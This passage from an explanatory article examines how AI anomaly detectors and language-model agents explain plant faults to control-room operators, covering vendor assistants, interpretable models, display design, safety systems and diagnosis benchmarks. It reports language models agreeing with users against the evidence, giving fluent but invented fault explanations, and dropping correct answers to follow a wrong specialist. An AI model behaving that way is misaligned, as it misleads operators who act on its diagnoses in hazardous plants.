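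Honeywell (2025) had earlier described one pilot at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. On a delayed coking unit, which breaks down heavy oil residue with heat, the assistant forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes ahead. The company called these results preliminary.

A few minutes' warning could be valuable, since ten more minutes would double the time that the accepted alarm rates allow for each alarm. But five successful forecasts aren't enough to judge how reliable the assistant is, because Honeywell's announcements give neither the number of false warnings nor the number of events it missed. Operators would soon learn to act on its warnings if it issued only six in all, but they might learn to ignore them if it issued 60.

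Prevented events are also hard to count. If an operator acts on a warning and no alarm follows, the warning may have prevented one, or there may never have been a problem. Engineers can distinguish these cases by first running the assistant for several months without showing operators its warnings, and comparing its forecasts with the alarms that follow.

These announcements describe warnings and advice rather than conversation. In 2025, Honeywell introduced a separate assistant for its performance-monitoring platform. Digital Refining's *Honeywell unveils innovative AI assistant for industrial operators* (2025) reports that engineers, plant managers and business leaders can question it in ordinary language.

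In June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a platform that makes automated decisions as well as recommendations. The company describes its work with Borouge International at the Ruwais complex in the United Arab Emirates as a proof of concept. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International* (2026) adds that the platform includes the Operations Assistant and was due to go on sale in the third quarter of 2026.

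Emerson, which supplies control systems to power stations and waterworks, is closer to the third view. Its Ovation Virtual Advisor already answers questions in ordinary language. Automation World reports that the company planned to release five further agents from autumn 2026. They work in the background and make recommendations:

- The Alarm Insight Agent ranks and summarises alarms during a flood.
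- The Root Cause Agent looks for causes in the running process as well as in the control system.
- The Predictive Maintenance Agent looks for early signs of equipment failure.
- The Loop Performance Monitor Agent identifies control loops that are working badly.
- The Sequence Assistant Agent gives guidance on automated control sequences.

The Alarm Insight Agent addresses the problem that overwhelmed the operators at Milford Haven, but it also carries the greatest risk. A summary of several hundred alarms has to leave most of them out, and it may omit the critical one. Emerson's descriptions are claims about what the agents will do. The fair test would be to replay recorded alarm floods and count how often the summary included the critical alarm.

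### Correcting the agent

The operator can also improve a diagnosis immediately by giving the agent new information. Suppose the operator replies that rain has soaked the coal. The Bayesian network's starting odds were two to one that wet coal, rather than a slipped damper, had caused this pattern. If the rain raises those odds to ten to one, the probability of wet coal after the software accounts for the order of events rises from 20% to 56%.

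The best action stays the same, however. With the invented losses used earlier, drying the coal has an expected loss of 3.7, and sending someone to check the damper has an expected loss of 3.1. The agent should report that wet coal is now the more likely cause but that checking the damper is still the better first step. Language models are prone to agreeing with users, so one without such a calculation might agree with the operator and stop recommending the damper check.

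This correction changes only the current diagnosis, whereas retraining the detector affects every later alert. The EXPLAIN guidebook says retraining can take hours or days for a complex model. It can also make the detector miss real faults. Suppose the mill clears without help and the operator rejects the alert as false. Engineers then add that hour to the records of normal running and retrain the autoencoder. If its expected values move halfway towards the faulty readings, every deviation halves and the anomaly score drops from 30 to 7.5, below the threshold of 20. The detector will then raise no alert the next time a damper slips in the same way. The Boxberg operators feared that "chronic dissenters" would cause this kind of damage.

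The guidebook lists a gentler method, a "spam filter" that holds back anomalies similar to those users have rejected. The detector can stay unchanged, so engineers could inspect the filter and remove an entry that turned out to hide a real fault. Other methods use corrections to the explanation instead of the alert. An operator might agree that the mill is abnormal but point out that the outdoor temperature is irrelevant. One such method, CAIPI, creates extra training examples in which the irrelevant measurement varies while the correct answer stays the same.

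A single "dismiss" button makes careless feedback more likely. An operator who dismisses an alert when many arrive at once may only want to clear the screen. Separate buttons for "not now", "false alert" and "fixed" would prevent the software from treating all three as the same judgement. Even then, an operator's first opinion shouldn't become training data until someone has checked the equipment.

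When feedback conflicts, the guidebook suggests combining several people's answers, giving more weight to experience, asking experts to review doubtful cases, or limiting feedback to qualified users. These are reasonable ways to filter opinions, but experienced people can still be wrong. If a veteran blames wet coal and a new field operator finds the damper half shut, the inspection should count for more. Hashmati and colleagues recommend showing earlier comments beside the forecast that the model made at the time, so that operators can compare their assessments. This would also help engineers find disagreements worth investigating.

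Operators need a reason to give feedback. In workshops with six pulp mill operators, some said they would get tired of rating forecasts because only the AI would benefit. They preferred the interactive graph, which would help them plan while collecting information for the model. They agreed that statistics on how the AI had improved would be useful, but one objected to a competition for points because the whole shift works towards the same goal.

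Hashmati and colleagues suggest that entries on the graph could also label the training data. But an operator who drags "moist wood chips" onto the graph may be reporting that the chips are moist or asking what would happen if they were. The software has to store facts and hypothetical cases separately, or the model will learn from events that never took place.

### Limited attention and fluent text

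Critics object that operators have no time for conversations. The language-model message about the mill takes about 20 seconds to read and over half a minute to hear, and typing a question takes even longer. In the last minutes at Milford Haven, eight more alarms would have arrived while an operator was reading a message that long.

Klein and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They listed managing attention and the effort of coordination among the challenges for automation in a team, so an agent that interrupts too often is a poor team member by their standard. Supporters can also answer that questions are optional and that a good answer may replace the pulp mill operators' long searches through old records. For a slow fault such as the mill filling up, an agent that finds the right case in seconds could free the operators' attention.

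This view is convincing for slow faults and for the engineer who investigates the next morning, but it doesn't work for an alarm flood. During a flood, the agent should stop inviting questions and show a short list in a fixed format that operators have practised with. Even a good summary won't help if operators have to learn a new layout during the emergency.

The persuasiveness of fluent text is harder to deal with. A language model can write "Wet coal is collecting in the mill and has begun to choke the air flow", or an equally clear and believable sentence that blames a damper. Both explanations fit the current readings, and the operator cannot tell from the quality of the writing which is true. A paragraph reads like a colleague's finished diagnosis, while a bar chart at least looks like a calculation that someone still has to interpret.

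Operators may also like an explanation that doesn't help them. Sado and colleagues cite an experiment by Hase and Bansal on whether explanations helped people predict what a model would do. The explanations people considered good didn't necessarily help. The EXPLAIN guidebook advises caution with language models because of invented content and over-reliance. Over-reliance here means following the agent's advice when the operator could have recognised it as wrong.

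Supporters of the third view argue that questions are the remedy, because an operator who can challenge a diagnosis needn't accept it. Questions help when they bring out a new fact, such as which reading changed first. They help less when the operator only asks whether the agent is sure, because the same model answers from the same data and may defend its mistake just as fluently. In the mill case, the operator would learn more from a field operator standing at the damper.

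## Fourth view: rely on simple models, good displays and independent protection

The first three views accept a detector whose workings people can't follow and try to make its output useful. Supporters of the fourth view doubt that anyone should rely heavily on an explanation added to an opaque model in a plant where a mistake can kill people. They would rather use models that people can read, show operators the process itself, and leave the final protection to equipment that works whether or not anyone understands what is happening. No single author makes the whole case, which draws on the work of a computer scientist, two control room design specialists, alarm engineers, writers of safety standards and a psychologist.

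### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She writes that a post hoc explanation is usually a second model that imitates the first. Nobody would need the original if the second model always matched it. If the second model matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which one.

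An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history, which correlate with race, so an imitation could reproduce their predictions from race even though the original never used it. Correlated sensors create the same risk in a plant. Coal feed and motor current normally rise together, so an imitation might attribute an alert to the current when the detector based it on the feed.

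This objection applies strongly to LIME, because LIME fits a separate formula to the detector's scores. It largely doesn't apply to contribution plots, whose bars are the actual terms of the anomaly score. But another of Rudin's objections does apply to them. She shows an image classifier whose heat maps look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. The coal mill's contribution plot has a similar weakness, since wet coal and a slipped damper produce the same bars.

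Rudin also argues that people can combine a readable model with facts from outside the data. An operator who knows that rain has soaked the coal can check whether moisture is among the inputs. Large models also have more inputs that can be wrong. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, needs more than 130 factors, so if people mistype 1% of the entries, over half of the forms will contain an error. Suppose each of a unit's 300 sensors gives bad readings 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. A detector that uses all of them has at least one bad input 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a model with five inputs.

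Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict, particularly for structured data whose features have a natural meaning. This challenges the usual defence of opaque models, that they are more accurate. Her best evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and reprocessing the data. The most accurate models used only a few meaningful features.

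Process data meet part of her condition because a pressure, unlike a single pixel, has a natural meaning. But in her cases, researchers can score competing models against known outcomes, such as a failed cable or an arrest. A plant has few recorded faults, so it is harder to show that a simple detector is as good as a complex one.

For a single machine her argument holds up well. Because pressure loss rises roughly with the square of the flow, an engineer could monitor the mill with one ratio:

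r = differential pressure / (air flow)²

If the pressure rises by 20% while the flow falls by 20%, r grows by a factor of 1.2 / 0.8² ≈ 1.9. An operator can understand that the mill is resisting the air almost twice as much as usual. The formula also includes the curve that PCA can't learn, so this check doesn't need an autoencoder. Each coal feed needs its own normal value of r, because the mill holds more coal when the feed is higher.

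A whole unit is harder to model, because engineers will write formulas only for the relationships they already know. Many small models also produce many false alerts between them. If each of 100 models raises a false alert every 100 days, the operator gets an average of one a day.

Simple models may also miss a fault in its early stages. Suppose a fault shifts 20 independent signals by one standard deviation each. In normal running, the sum of their squared deviations averages 20 and rarely strays more than about 13 from that. The fault raises the average to 40, though no single signal looks unusual. A detector that combines the signals therefore has a good chance of catching this fault, while separate limits would probably miss it. But PCA also combines signals, and an engineer can at least inspect its weights. The case for a large neural network depends on faults that show up only in complicated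 relationships among many signals. A plant could find out how common these are by running a readable model and an autoencoder on the same records, then checking which real faults only the autoencoder caught.

Rudin describes a spectrum from fully readable models to models with light constraints, such as a rule that the output must rise when a certain input rises. Engineers could take a middle course and build an autoencoder whose expected motor current always rises with coal feed. Nobody could read the whole network, but it could no longer learn that current falls as feed rises.

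### Displays that show the physics

Ecological interface design is a method for drawing a plant's physical relationships on the screen, so that operators can see when one of them breaks. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) developed it for events that neither operators nor designers had foreseen. They consider such events the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. Designers can't draw a display for a fault they haven't thought of, but any fault breaks some relationship that holds in normal running. If the screen shows every relationship that matters to the plant's goals, the operator has a chance of spotting the break.

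Designers find these relationships through a work domain analysis, which describes the same plant at five levels. Each level serves the purposes of the level above it. For the coal mill, the analysis might look like this:

| Level | Coal mill |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | give the burners enough dry, fine coal |
| Abstract function | coal in = coal out + coal that collects in the mill |
| Generalised function | grinding, drying, carrying the powder away |
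| Physical function | feeder, motor, fan and damper, with their settings and limits |
| Physical form | where the damper is and what it looks like |

An operator can start at the top and work down. The burners are short of coal, so more coal must be entering the mill than leaving it. The mill is not carrying away enough powder. That function depends on the fan and the damper, and the bottom level shows the field operator where to find them.

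Three principles govern how the screen presents this. Operators should be able to act directly on the objects they see. Each physical constraint should have its own visual cue, which always means the same thing. And the display should show all the levels, so operators don't have to keep the whole network of causes in their heads.

Vicente and Rasmussen illustrate the second principle with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators judged the amount of water in the reactor's cooling circuit by the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. This worked as long as the circuit was in its usual state. When the water reached boiling conditions and steam pockets formed, the level was no longer a valid guide, and the operators wrongly concluded there was plenty of water. Leo Beltracchi later designed a display that plots the plant's steam cycle on a graph of temperature against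 entropy, which lets operators see directly that the coolant has reached boiling conditions.

A simpler display for the coal mill could plot air flow on the horizontal axis and differential pressure on the vertical. A shaded band shows where a healthy mill runs, a dot marks the present state, and a fading trail shows the last half hour. Wet coal makes the dot climb out of the band and then move left, while a slipping damper makes it move left first and then climb. The dot ends up in the same place either way, but the operator can tell the likely cause from the shape of the trail, without an anomaly score.

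In an early experiment, Vicente and Rasmussen compared two displays of a simulated water-heating process. One showed only equipment settings and target variables, and the other added the higher levels of the analysis. Participants watched each event for 25 to 30 seconds and then diagnosed it. The fuller display improved diagnosis mainly for people with expert knowledge of the theory, although a plant's newest operators need the most help.

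Later experiments used professional operators. *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) compared two ecological displays with the plant's current screens in an industrial simulator. With either display, operators finished faster and took fewer control actions, but only the one that also included information about their tasks improved their diagnoses. The results suggest that showing the physics is not always enough and that operators also benefit from information organised around their tasks.

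*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports a study in which six licensed crews used traditional, improved and ecological displays in turn in a full simulator of a 1,200-megawatt nuclear plant. The plant's procedures contained solutions for only half the scenarios. A process expert scored the turbine operators' actions before and after the first alarm. The ecological displays had a marked advantage in monitoring for unforeseen events but made no difference elsewhere, although the researchers had expected them to help operators solve the unforeseen problems too. The result is especially relevant to anomaly alerts because learned detectors are meant to help before any alarm, and here better displays helped in that period without a detector. Six crews is a small sample, though.

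Designers using this method can show only the relationships they know and the quantities that sensors measure or software can estimate. In the coal mill, the mass balance needs the flow of powder to the burners, which the five measurements don't include. The method has also spread slowly. More than 15 years after its introduction, Lau and colleagues wrote that the nuclear industry had yet to adopt it widely.

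### Fewer alarms

The fourth view also calls for alarm rationalisation, because a better display won't help operators who spend the shift acknowledging alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre advises plants to begin with a written philosophy that sets out who is responsible for what and how to assign priorities. Engineers then measure the existing system. If a few alarms, known as "bad actors", cause most of the noise, fixing those may be enough. If too many alarms have a high priority, the team should review the whole list. The target is about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Engineers can estimate the effect of their changes in advance by replaying the past month's alarms.

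Emerson (2026), which supplied the software for the project, says that Romania's Petromidia refinery cut its alarms in normal operation from more than two million a month to fewer than 50,000. Each operator now gets about 3.5 alarms every ten minutes, which implies roughly 140 before the project. Emerson describes the new rate as within recommended limits, but it is more than three times the guideline for steady operation and would still count as poor on the IChemE scale.

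Kuwait's Mina Abdullah refinery added 33 units and 200,000 alarm points in a single project. In one part of the plant, each operator received over 450 alarms an hour, or one every eight seconds. Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues, who work for the refining company, describe how engineers compared the alarm settings in the contractors' documents with those in the control system. Staff from operations, safety and maintenance then reviewed the alarms in workshops. The number of alarms fell to less than a thirtieth of its earlier level, though some of that drop may have happened because the new plant was settling into normal operation.

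Neither account shows that operators made better decisions afterwards, and monthly totals are a poor guide to performance during upsets, when the IChemE Safety Centre says most alarm systems fail. Removing alarms can also remove information. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that companies struggle to cut alarms while keeping operators aware of the plant's state. Even so, a control room with 140 alarms per operator every ten minutes probably needs alarm rationalisation before an anomaly detector, because operators there have no time to read explanations.

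### Protection that needs no one's understanding

Under the fourth view, interlocks and shutdown systems protect against the most dangerous events. An interlock on the coal mill might prevent the feeder from starting until there is enough air. A safety instrumented system handles more demanding tasks and has its own sensors, logic unit and valves or switches. The drum that trips at 95 per cent full would have one.

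IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for these systems, requires engineers to assign each safety function a safety integrity level, which sets how reliable it has to be. A level 1 function may fail at most one time in 10 when the plant needs it, a level 2 function one time in 100, and a level 3 function one time in 1,000. If the drum would otherwise overfill once in 10 years, a level 2 trip reduces that to at most once in 1,000 years.

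Engineers can check such a claim with simple arithmetic. If a valve develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year and technicians test it every T years, it is unavailable for about λT/2 of the time. A valve that sticks once in 50 years and gets a yearly test is unavailable for 1% of the time. That is the whole allowance for level 2, so the plant needs a second valve or more frequent tests.

A learned model doesn't fit this calculation well. Engineers can estimate how quickly valves wear out, but a model tends to fail when the readings differ from its training data, and a yearly test on familiar data won't reveal that. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, describes the risks and available methods for three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions.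 The report therefore treats AI inside a safety function as a possibility. According to Nemko, a certification company, the report is informative rather than mandatory and provides a basis for a later specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

Supporters of the fourth view prefer conventional protection around the AI. An acting agent could adjust the coal feed, and a separate trip would stop the feed if the air flow fell too low, whatever the agent had calculated. The trip has to be independent of the agent. If both use the same flow sensor, one fault can give both a wrong reading.

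Speed is another reason to take people out of this layer. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that failures developing within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### The skills that automation erodes

Bainbridge's main argument is about slower failures, which designers leave to the operator. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of other tasks, including the abnormal situations that nobody could specify. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest cases with very little practice, because the automation does everything else.

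Bainbridge describes several ways automation can leave operators less prepared to take over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth. After years of watching a screen, an experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one. Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge of the plant that they seldom use. Those who controlled a plant by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system doesn't have that time. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.

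An explanation restores little of this. An operator can learn from it that air flow fell first and that the damper is the likely cause, but won't get a feel for how fast to cut the coal, or the experience needed to notice that the explanation is wrong. Explanations might even make matters worse. Bainbridge wrote that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking.

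To keep operators in practice, she suggests that they control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or train on a simulator. Simulator training should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The most successful automated plants may need to spend the most on training, since their operators rarely step in. At Boxberg, where operators say almost nothing happens on a good shift, such training would be a serious expense.

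Bainbridge only partly supports the fourth view. She suspected that operators might learn less about a process if a display presented it so well that they never had to think. She also pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting its effects until it is too late, as the mill's controller may do when the coal is wet. She proposed that the automatic system also watch for unusual movements in the variables, much as an anomaly detector does. But she agrees with Rudin on the choice of model. She wrote that if operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a pace they can follow, even when other methods are more efficient.

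### Diagnosis and search

Defenders of explanations reply that protection stops a plant without diagnosing the fault. If the mill trips on low air flow, the boiler loses part of its fuel, and somebody still has to find the slipped damper or the mill will trip again after the restart. An early alert with a correct explanation might have prevented the shutdown.

Protection also depends on what its designers foresaw. At Milford Haven, the flare line was not designed to carry the liquid that the relief system sent into it. Vicente and Rasmussen's warning about unforeseen events applies to safety equipment as well as displays.

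Operators still have to search displays for faults. Vicente and Rasmussen deliberately gave the operator full responsibility for detecting, diagnosing and correcting them. The graph of the coal mill works only if someone is looking at it, and a power station has several mills and much other equipment. Bainbridge wrote that in a plant with many control loops nobody can get to the right part quickly without alarms, and that even motivated people can't watch a screen for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Ordinary screens offer even less help. *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations* (Schwartz, Ikuma and Harvey, 2015) reviewed the displays at several petrochemical sites and found that none assisted the operator's decisions, because they only supplied data that operators had to put together themselves.

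A plant could combine the two approaches. A learned detector could monitor all the signals and bring up the graph for the right mill when its score rose. The operator would use the air flow and pressure to judge whether there was a fault, so a false alert would usually take only a quick look to dismiss. The detector could remain opaque because nobody would have to act on its reasons. The trip would still work if both the detector and the operator missed the fault.

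## Do the explanations name the right cause?

An agent that names a cause has to name the right one, because people will act on it, unlike a detector that only brings up a display. If the alert on the coal mill wrongly gives wet coal as the cause, the operator may dry the coal with hotter air and leave the real fault, a half-shut damper, uncorrected. Researchers have measured how often explanations name the right cause, mostly in simulations and small test plants, and the results are worse than early papers suggested.

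### Right alert, faithful explanation, true cause

An alert with an explanation makes three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | In the coal mill | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector is right. | The mill is not running normally. | Compare the alerts with the plant's records. |
| The explanation is faithful to the detector. | Differential pressure makes up 53% of the score. | Change the reading and recalculate the score. |
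| The explanation names the true fault. | The damper has slipped. | Send someone to look at the damper. |

In the mill, the alert is right and the contribution plot is faithful to the detector, because its bars are the terms of the detector's score. But the pressure at the top of the chart is only a symptom of the fault. A language model with no access to the detector might correctly guess "damper" from general knowledge of mills, but its explanation would not be faithful. The operator needs to know the true fault, while faithfulness matters more to an engineer who has to find out why a detector keeps raising false alerts.

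Faithfulness is also much easier to test, since testing it takes only the model and a computer. Testing whether an explanation names the true fault requires knowing what the fault was.

### Attribution tested on known faults

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) reports one of the broadest tests of whether explanations name the right cause. The test used data in which someone had deliberately changed the value of a particular sensor or actuator (a device the control system operates, such as a valve or pump). Such data comes from security research, but each change can serve as a known fault because its location is recorded.

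The team scored 156 of these faults. 43 came from SWaT, a water-treatment test plant in Singapore, and 24 from WADI, a related water-distribution plant. The other 89 came from a public simulator of the Tennessee Eastman process, which the team modified so that it could shift a chosen signal by two to five standard deviations while the rest of the plant responded. They have published 286 simulated faults in all.

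The team trained five detectors on normal data. Two are statistical methods that treat each signal separately. AR predicts a signal from its own last ten values, and PASAD measures how far a signal's recent pattern has moved from normal. The other three are neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM) that predict all the signals together from the previous 50 readings. Each signal has its own error, as with the autoencoder at Boxberg, so the simplest explanation ranks the signals by error. The team compared this ranking with eight attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME, LEMNA (a more flexible relative of LIME) and the saliency map, which uses the network's internal gradients to estimate how strongly each input affects the score.

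Their measure of accuracy, AvgRank, is the average position of the faulty signal in the ranking, as a fraction of the number of signals:

AvgRank = (1/N) Σ rᵢ / dᵢ

Here N is the number of faults, rᵢ is the faulty signal's position for fault i, and dᵢ is the number of signals in that plant. A perfect method would score close to 0, and a random ranking would score about 0.5. When the team ranked signals by error at the moment of the alert, they got these results:

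| Detector | Faults detected | Faulty signal ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

The best detector ranked the faulty signal first in only 39% of the faults it caught. If the neural networks' average rankings carried over to a unit with 300 signals, the faulty one would rank around 42nd to 56th. The typical result was better than that, because the faulty signal was in the top five for more than half of the faults and a minority of bad misses worsened the average, but an operator can't tell which alerts are the bad misses.

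Earlier papers reported better results. One reported that a few top-ranked signals were enough to locate eight of the ten attacks it tested, but the SWaT data contains 32. Another tested only two attacks. Fung and colleagues got lower figures largely because they scored every attack that the detectors caught.

The two statistical detectors caught the most faults but explained them worst. Fung and colleagues suggest this is because the detectors can't use relationships between signals, so every signal that reacts to a fault looks like a separate anomaly. Chance may also have contributed. An alert counted as a detection if it came at any time during the fault, and the threshold for these two detectors flagged one normal reading in 200. If readings were independent, 200 normal ones would trigger at least one alert 63% of the time. Such an alert can coincide with a real fault and count as a detection,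 even though its explanation is unrelated to the fault.

### The timing of the alert

Before using the known faults, the team in effect tested faithfulness by changing one input in normal data and checking whether each method could find it. With the CNN on SWaT data, the changed signal's average position was 16.4 when ranked by error, but 2.6 with the saliency map, 2.6 with SHAP and 3.8 with LEMNA. On the known faults, the error ranking did better with the CNN, scoring an AvgRank of 0.187 compared with 0.224 to 0.257 for the three attribution methods. The attribution methods were therefore worse at finding the fault, even though they were better at finding what influenced the network.

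Much of the difference came from how soon the alert followed the fault. An attribution method uses the 50 readings before the alert. If the detector reacts five seconds after the fault begins, about 45 of those readings are still normal, so few of them show the fault. With the CNN, about half of the alerts came within the first 50 seconds, and LEMNA's AvgRank for them was 0.388, not much better than guessing. For alerts between 50 and 100 seconds, it was 0.122.

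Late alerts can also make the cause harder to identify. In one SWaT case, a chemical sensor began giving a false reading, but its error was too small to trigger the GRU detector. The alert came more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had reacted and many healthy signals had also moved away from their expected values.

When the team instead started the 50 readings exactly when the fault began, LEMNA's AvgRank improved from about 0.24 to between 0.08 and 0.11 for the three networks. Nobody in a control room knows that starting time, but an agent could recalculate its explanation shortly after the alert. A combination of error ranking, saliency map and LEMNA worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alert. The team chose the weights for this combination on the same faults they scored, so it may do less well on new ones. For a slow fault, such as a mill filling with coal, waiting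 half a minute for a better explanation would do little harm. The agent should then mark its first ranking as provisional.

All the methods did worse on small deviations. Error ranking worked best for faulty sensors, while the attribution methods worked best for actuators with a continuous range. On/off valves and pumps were hard for every method.

Fung and colleagues also asked seven practitioners, mostly security specialists and engineers, how useful they would find lists of various lengths and error rates. A list of ten signals that omitted the faulty one 5% of the time scored 4.29 out of 5. With omissions 40% of the time, the score fell to 1.57, below the 2.43 for showing all 34 signals. The neural detectors' top-ten lists missed the faulty signal 28% to 34% of the time. Seven people are too few to set a standard, but their answers suggest that practitioners may prefer the complete list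 to a short one that often misses the faulty signal. Based on a later round of interviews, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, by Fung, Zeng and Bauer, lists technical capability, regulation and low trust in the technology among the obstacles to its adoption.

The test was easier than the coal mill case in one way, because the faulty item was always one of the signals. In the coal mill, no sensor measures either suspected cause, so no ranking of the readings could put either one first.

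### Scoring causes on the Tennessee Eastman process

Causal tracing is meant to fix this weakness. *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation* (2026) cites earlier work on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant, where the readings furthest from normal were often symptoms, not direct causes. The plant has a reactor, condenser, compressor, separator and stripper, with 41 measured variables and 12 that the control system adjusts. Of its 21 programmed faults, 15 have known causes, so it should be good for comparing methods.

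*Root-cause Analysis for Time-series Anomalies via Spatiotemporal Graphical Modeling* (2018) proposed a useful measure called "diagnosis cost", the number of variables an engineer would have to check, working down the list, to reach the cause. If the right variable is tenth, the diagnosis cost is ten. The paper's own method, which learns how signals influence one another, ranked the cause higher than both PCA and a model based on Granger causality on most faults. The causes of faults 5, 6, 12 and 21 were hard to find in the PCA-type rankings used for comparison.

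But researchers don't agree on which variables count as the right causes. *SCCAM* (2023) tested root-cause analysis on only two faults, 10 and 11, and took the stripper temperature (variable 18) and the reactor temperature (variable 9) as the true causes. The benchmark defines fault 10 as a varying feed temperature and fault 11 as a varying cooling-water temperature. The plant has no sensor for either, so the test's "true causes" were measured symptoms. *ABIGX* (2023) accepts three variables as root causes of fault 14, a sticking cooling-water valve. One of them is the reactor temperature, so a method could score a hit without pointing to the valve.

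Timing is a problem here too. To find its starting points, *Root-KGD* averages each variable's contribution over the first 100 samples after the fault begins. At the benchmark's standard rate of one sample every three minutes, this would take five hours, far longer than an operator can wait.

Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, applied SHAP and integrated gradients to the same neural network on Tennessee Eastman faults. Both methods picked the same variables in most cases. In some cases, SHAP came closer to the cause, judging by the researchers' knowledge of the process. The explanations helped to identify the part of the plant where the fault occurred. But agreement between the methods isn't enough to show that they found the cause, because both can faithfully explain a network that relies on a symptom.

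These papers use different faults, answers and amounts of data, so readers can't rank causal methods from their results. The case for causal tracing still rests mainly on the argument that it is designed to answer the right question.

### Language models on the same faults

*FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could turn a contribution plot into a diagnosis. When PCA detected a Tennessee Eastman fault, the software gave the model a detailed description of the process and the deviations of the six variables with the largest contributions. The model had to name three possible causes and explain how each would lead to the deviations. The researchers tried OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, with and without a list of the 15 known faults.

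PCA never detected four of the 15 faults. With the list, GPT-4o gave the correct cause for seven of the other 11, and o1-preview did so for nine. Without the list, each model gave a correct or related cause for eight.

The scoring was lenient. An answer counted as correct if any of its three causes was right, and similar faults counted as the same. Under these rules, three causes picked at random from the list would be right for about four of the 11 faults. GPT-4o included a loss of feed A among its three causes for all 11, so some of its answers did little to distinguish one fault from another. If only the first-named cause counts, GPT-4o was right four times and o1-preview five. The sample is small, so o1-preview's score of nine out of 11 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 52% to 95%.

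The researchers compared the answers with the known faults and marked passages in the explanations that they considered invented. They don't report how often these occurred, but they give examples. When the feed temperature varied (fault 10), GPT-4o linked a higher feed rate to the stripper's steam flow without any real reason. The wrong diagnosis from o1-preview was harder to catch because each step of its explanation was plausible. It named a slow decline in the reaction as the cause, described how the controllers would respond, and concluded that this accounted for all six deviations. When the reaction really was declining (fault 13) and the model had no list, it named a shortage of feed D as the cause and again accounted for all six deviations.

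Both models failed on fault 10 by the standard in *FaultExplainer*. Khan and colleagues partly blame PCA, because the six variables it selected weren't directly related to the cause. But those variables contained the stripper temperature, which *SCCAM* counts as the true cause of the same fault, so by that standard the contribution list included the cause.

A well-written report can also score highly when its diagnosis is wrong. Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, had ten language models call neural-network classifiers and report on 100 Tennessee Eastman samples. Another language model graded the reports. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash named fault 15 as the most likely, with about 30% confidence, and listed faults 21 and 9 as alternatives, one of which was the true fault. The report got half marks for accuracy and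 five out of five for quality. The quality score is defensible because the report was clear and stated its uncertainty, but a plant that used such scores to choose an agent would be comparing how well the agents write.

### Newer models and a simple classifier

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, ran a similar test on seven much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For each of 150 Tennessee Eastman runs, the models received a numerical summary and chose between normal operation and five faults. Each model answered once alone and once with the diagnosis of a specialist classifier. The specialist was a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers engineers use.

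| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone (average) | 64.7% |
| Language models with the specialist's diagnosis (average) | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Right choice between the two every time | 92.8% |

These figures aren't comparable with those from *FaultExplainer*, because the models chose only one answer, from fewer options. They do show that the age of language models isn't the only reason they misdiagnose plant faults. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the specialist's accuracy on its own, but the average model did much worse.

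The specialist's diagnosis helped the language models, but on average they would have done better by simply repeating it. Their most common failure was to ignore a correction. The models still gave a wrong answer in 140 of the 295 cases where they had been wrong and the specialist was right. The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly every correction but also changed nine of its 12 correct answers to wrong ones when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all its correct answers but accepted none of the 15 corrections.

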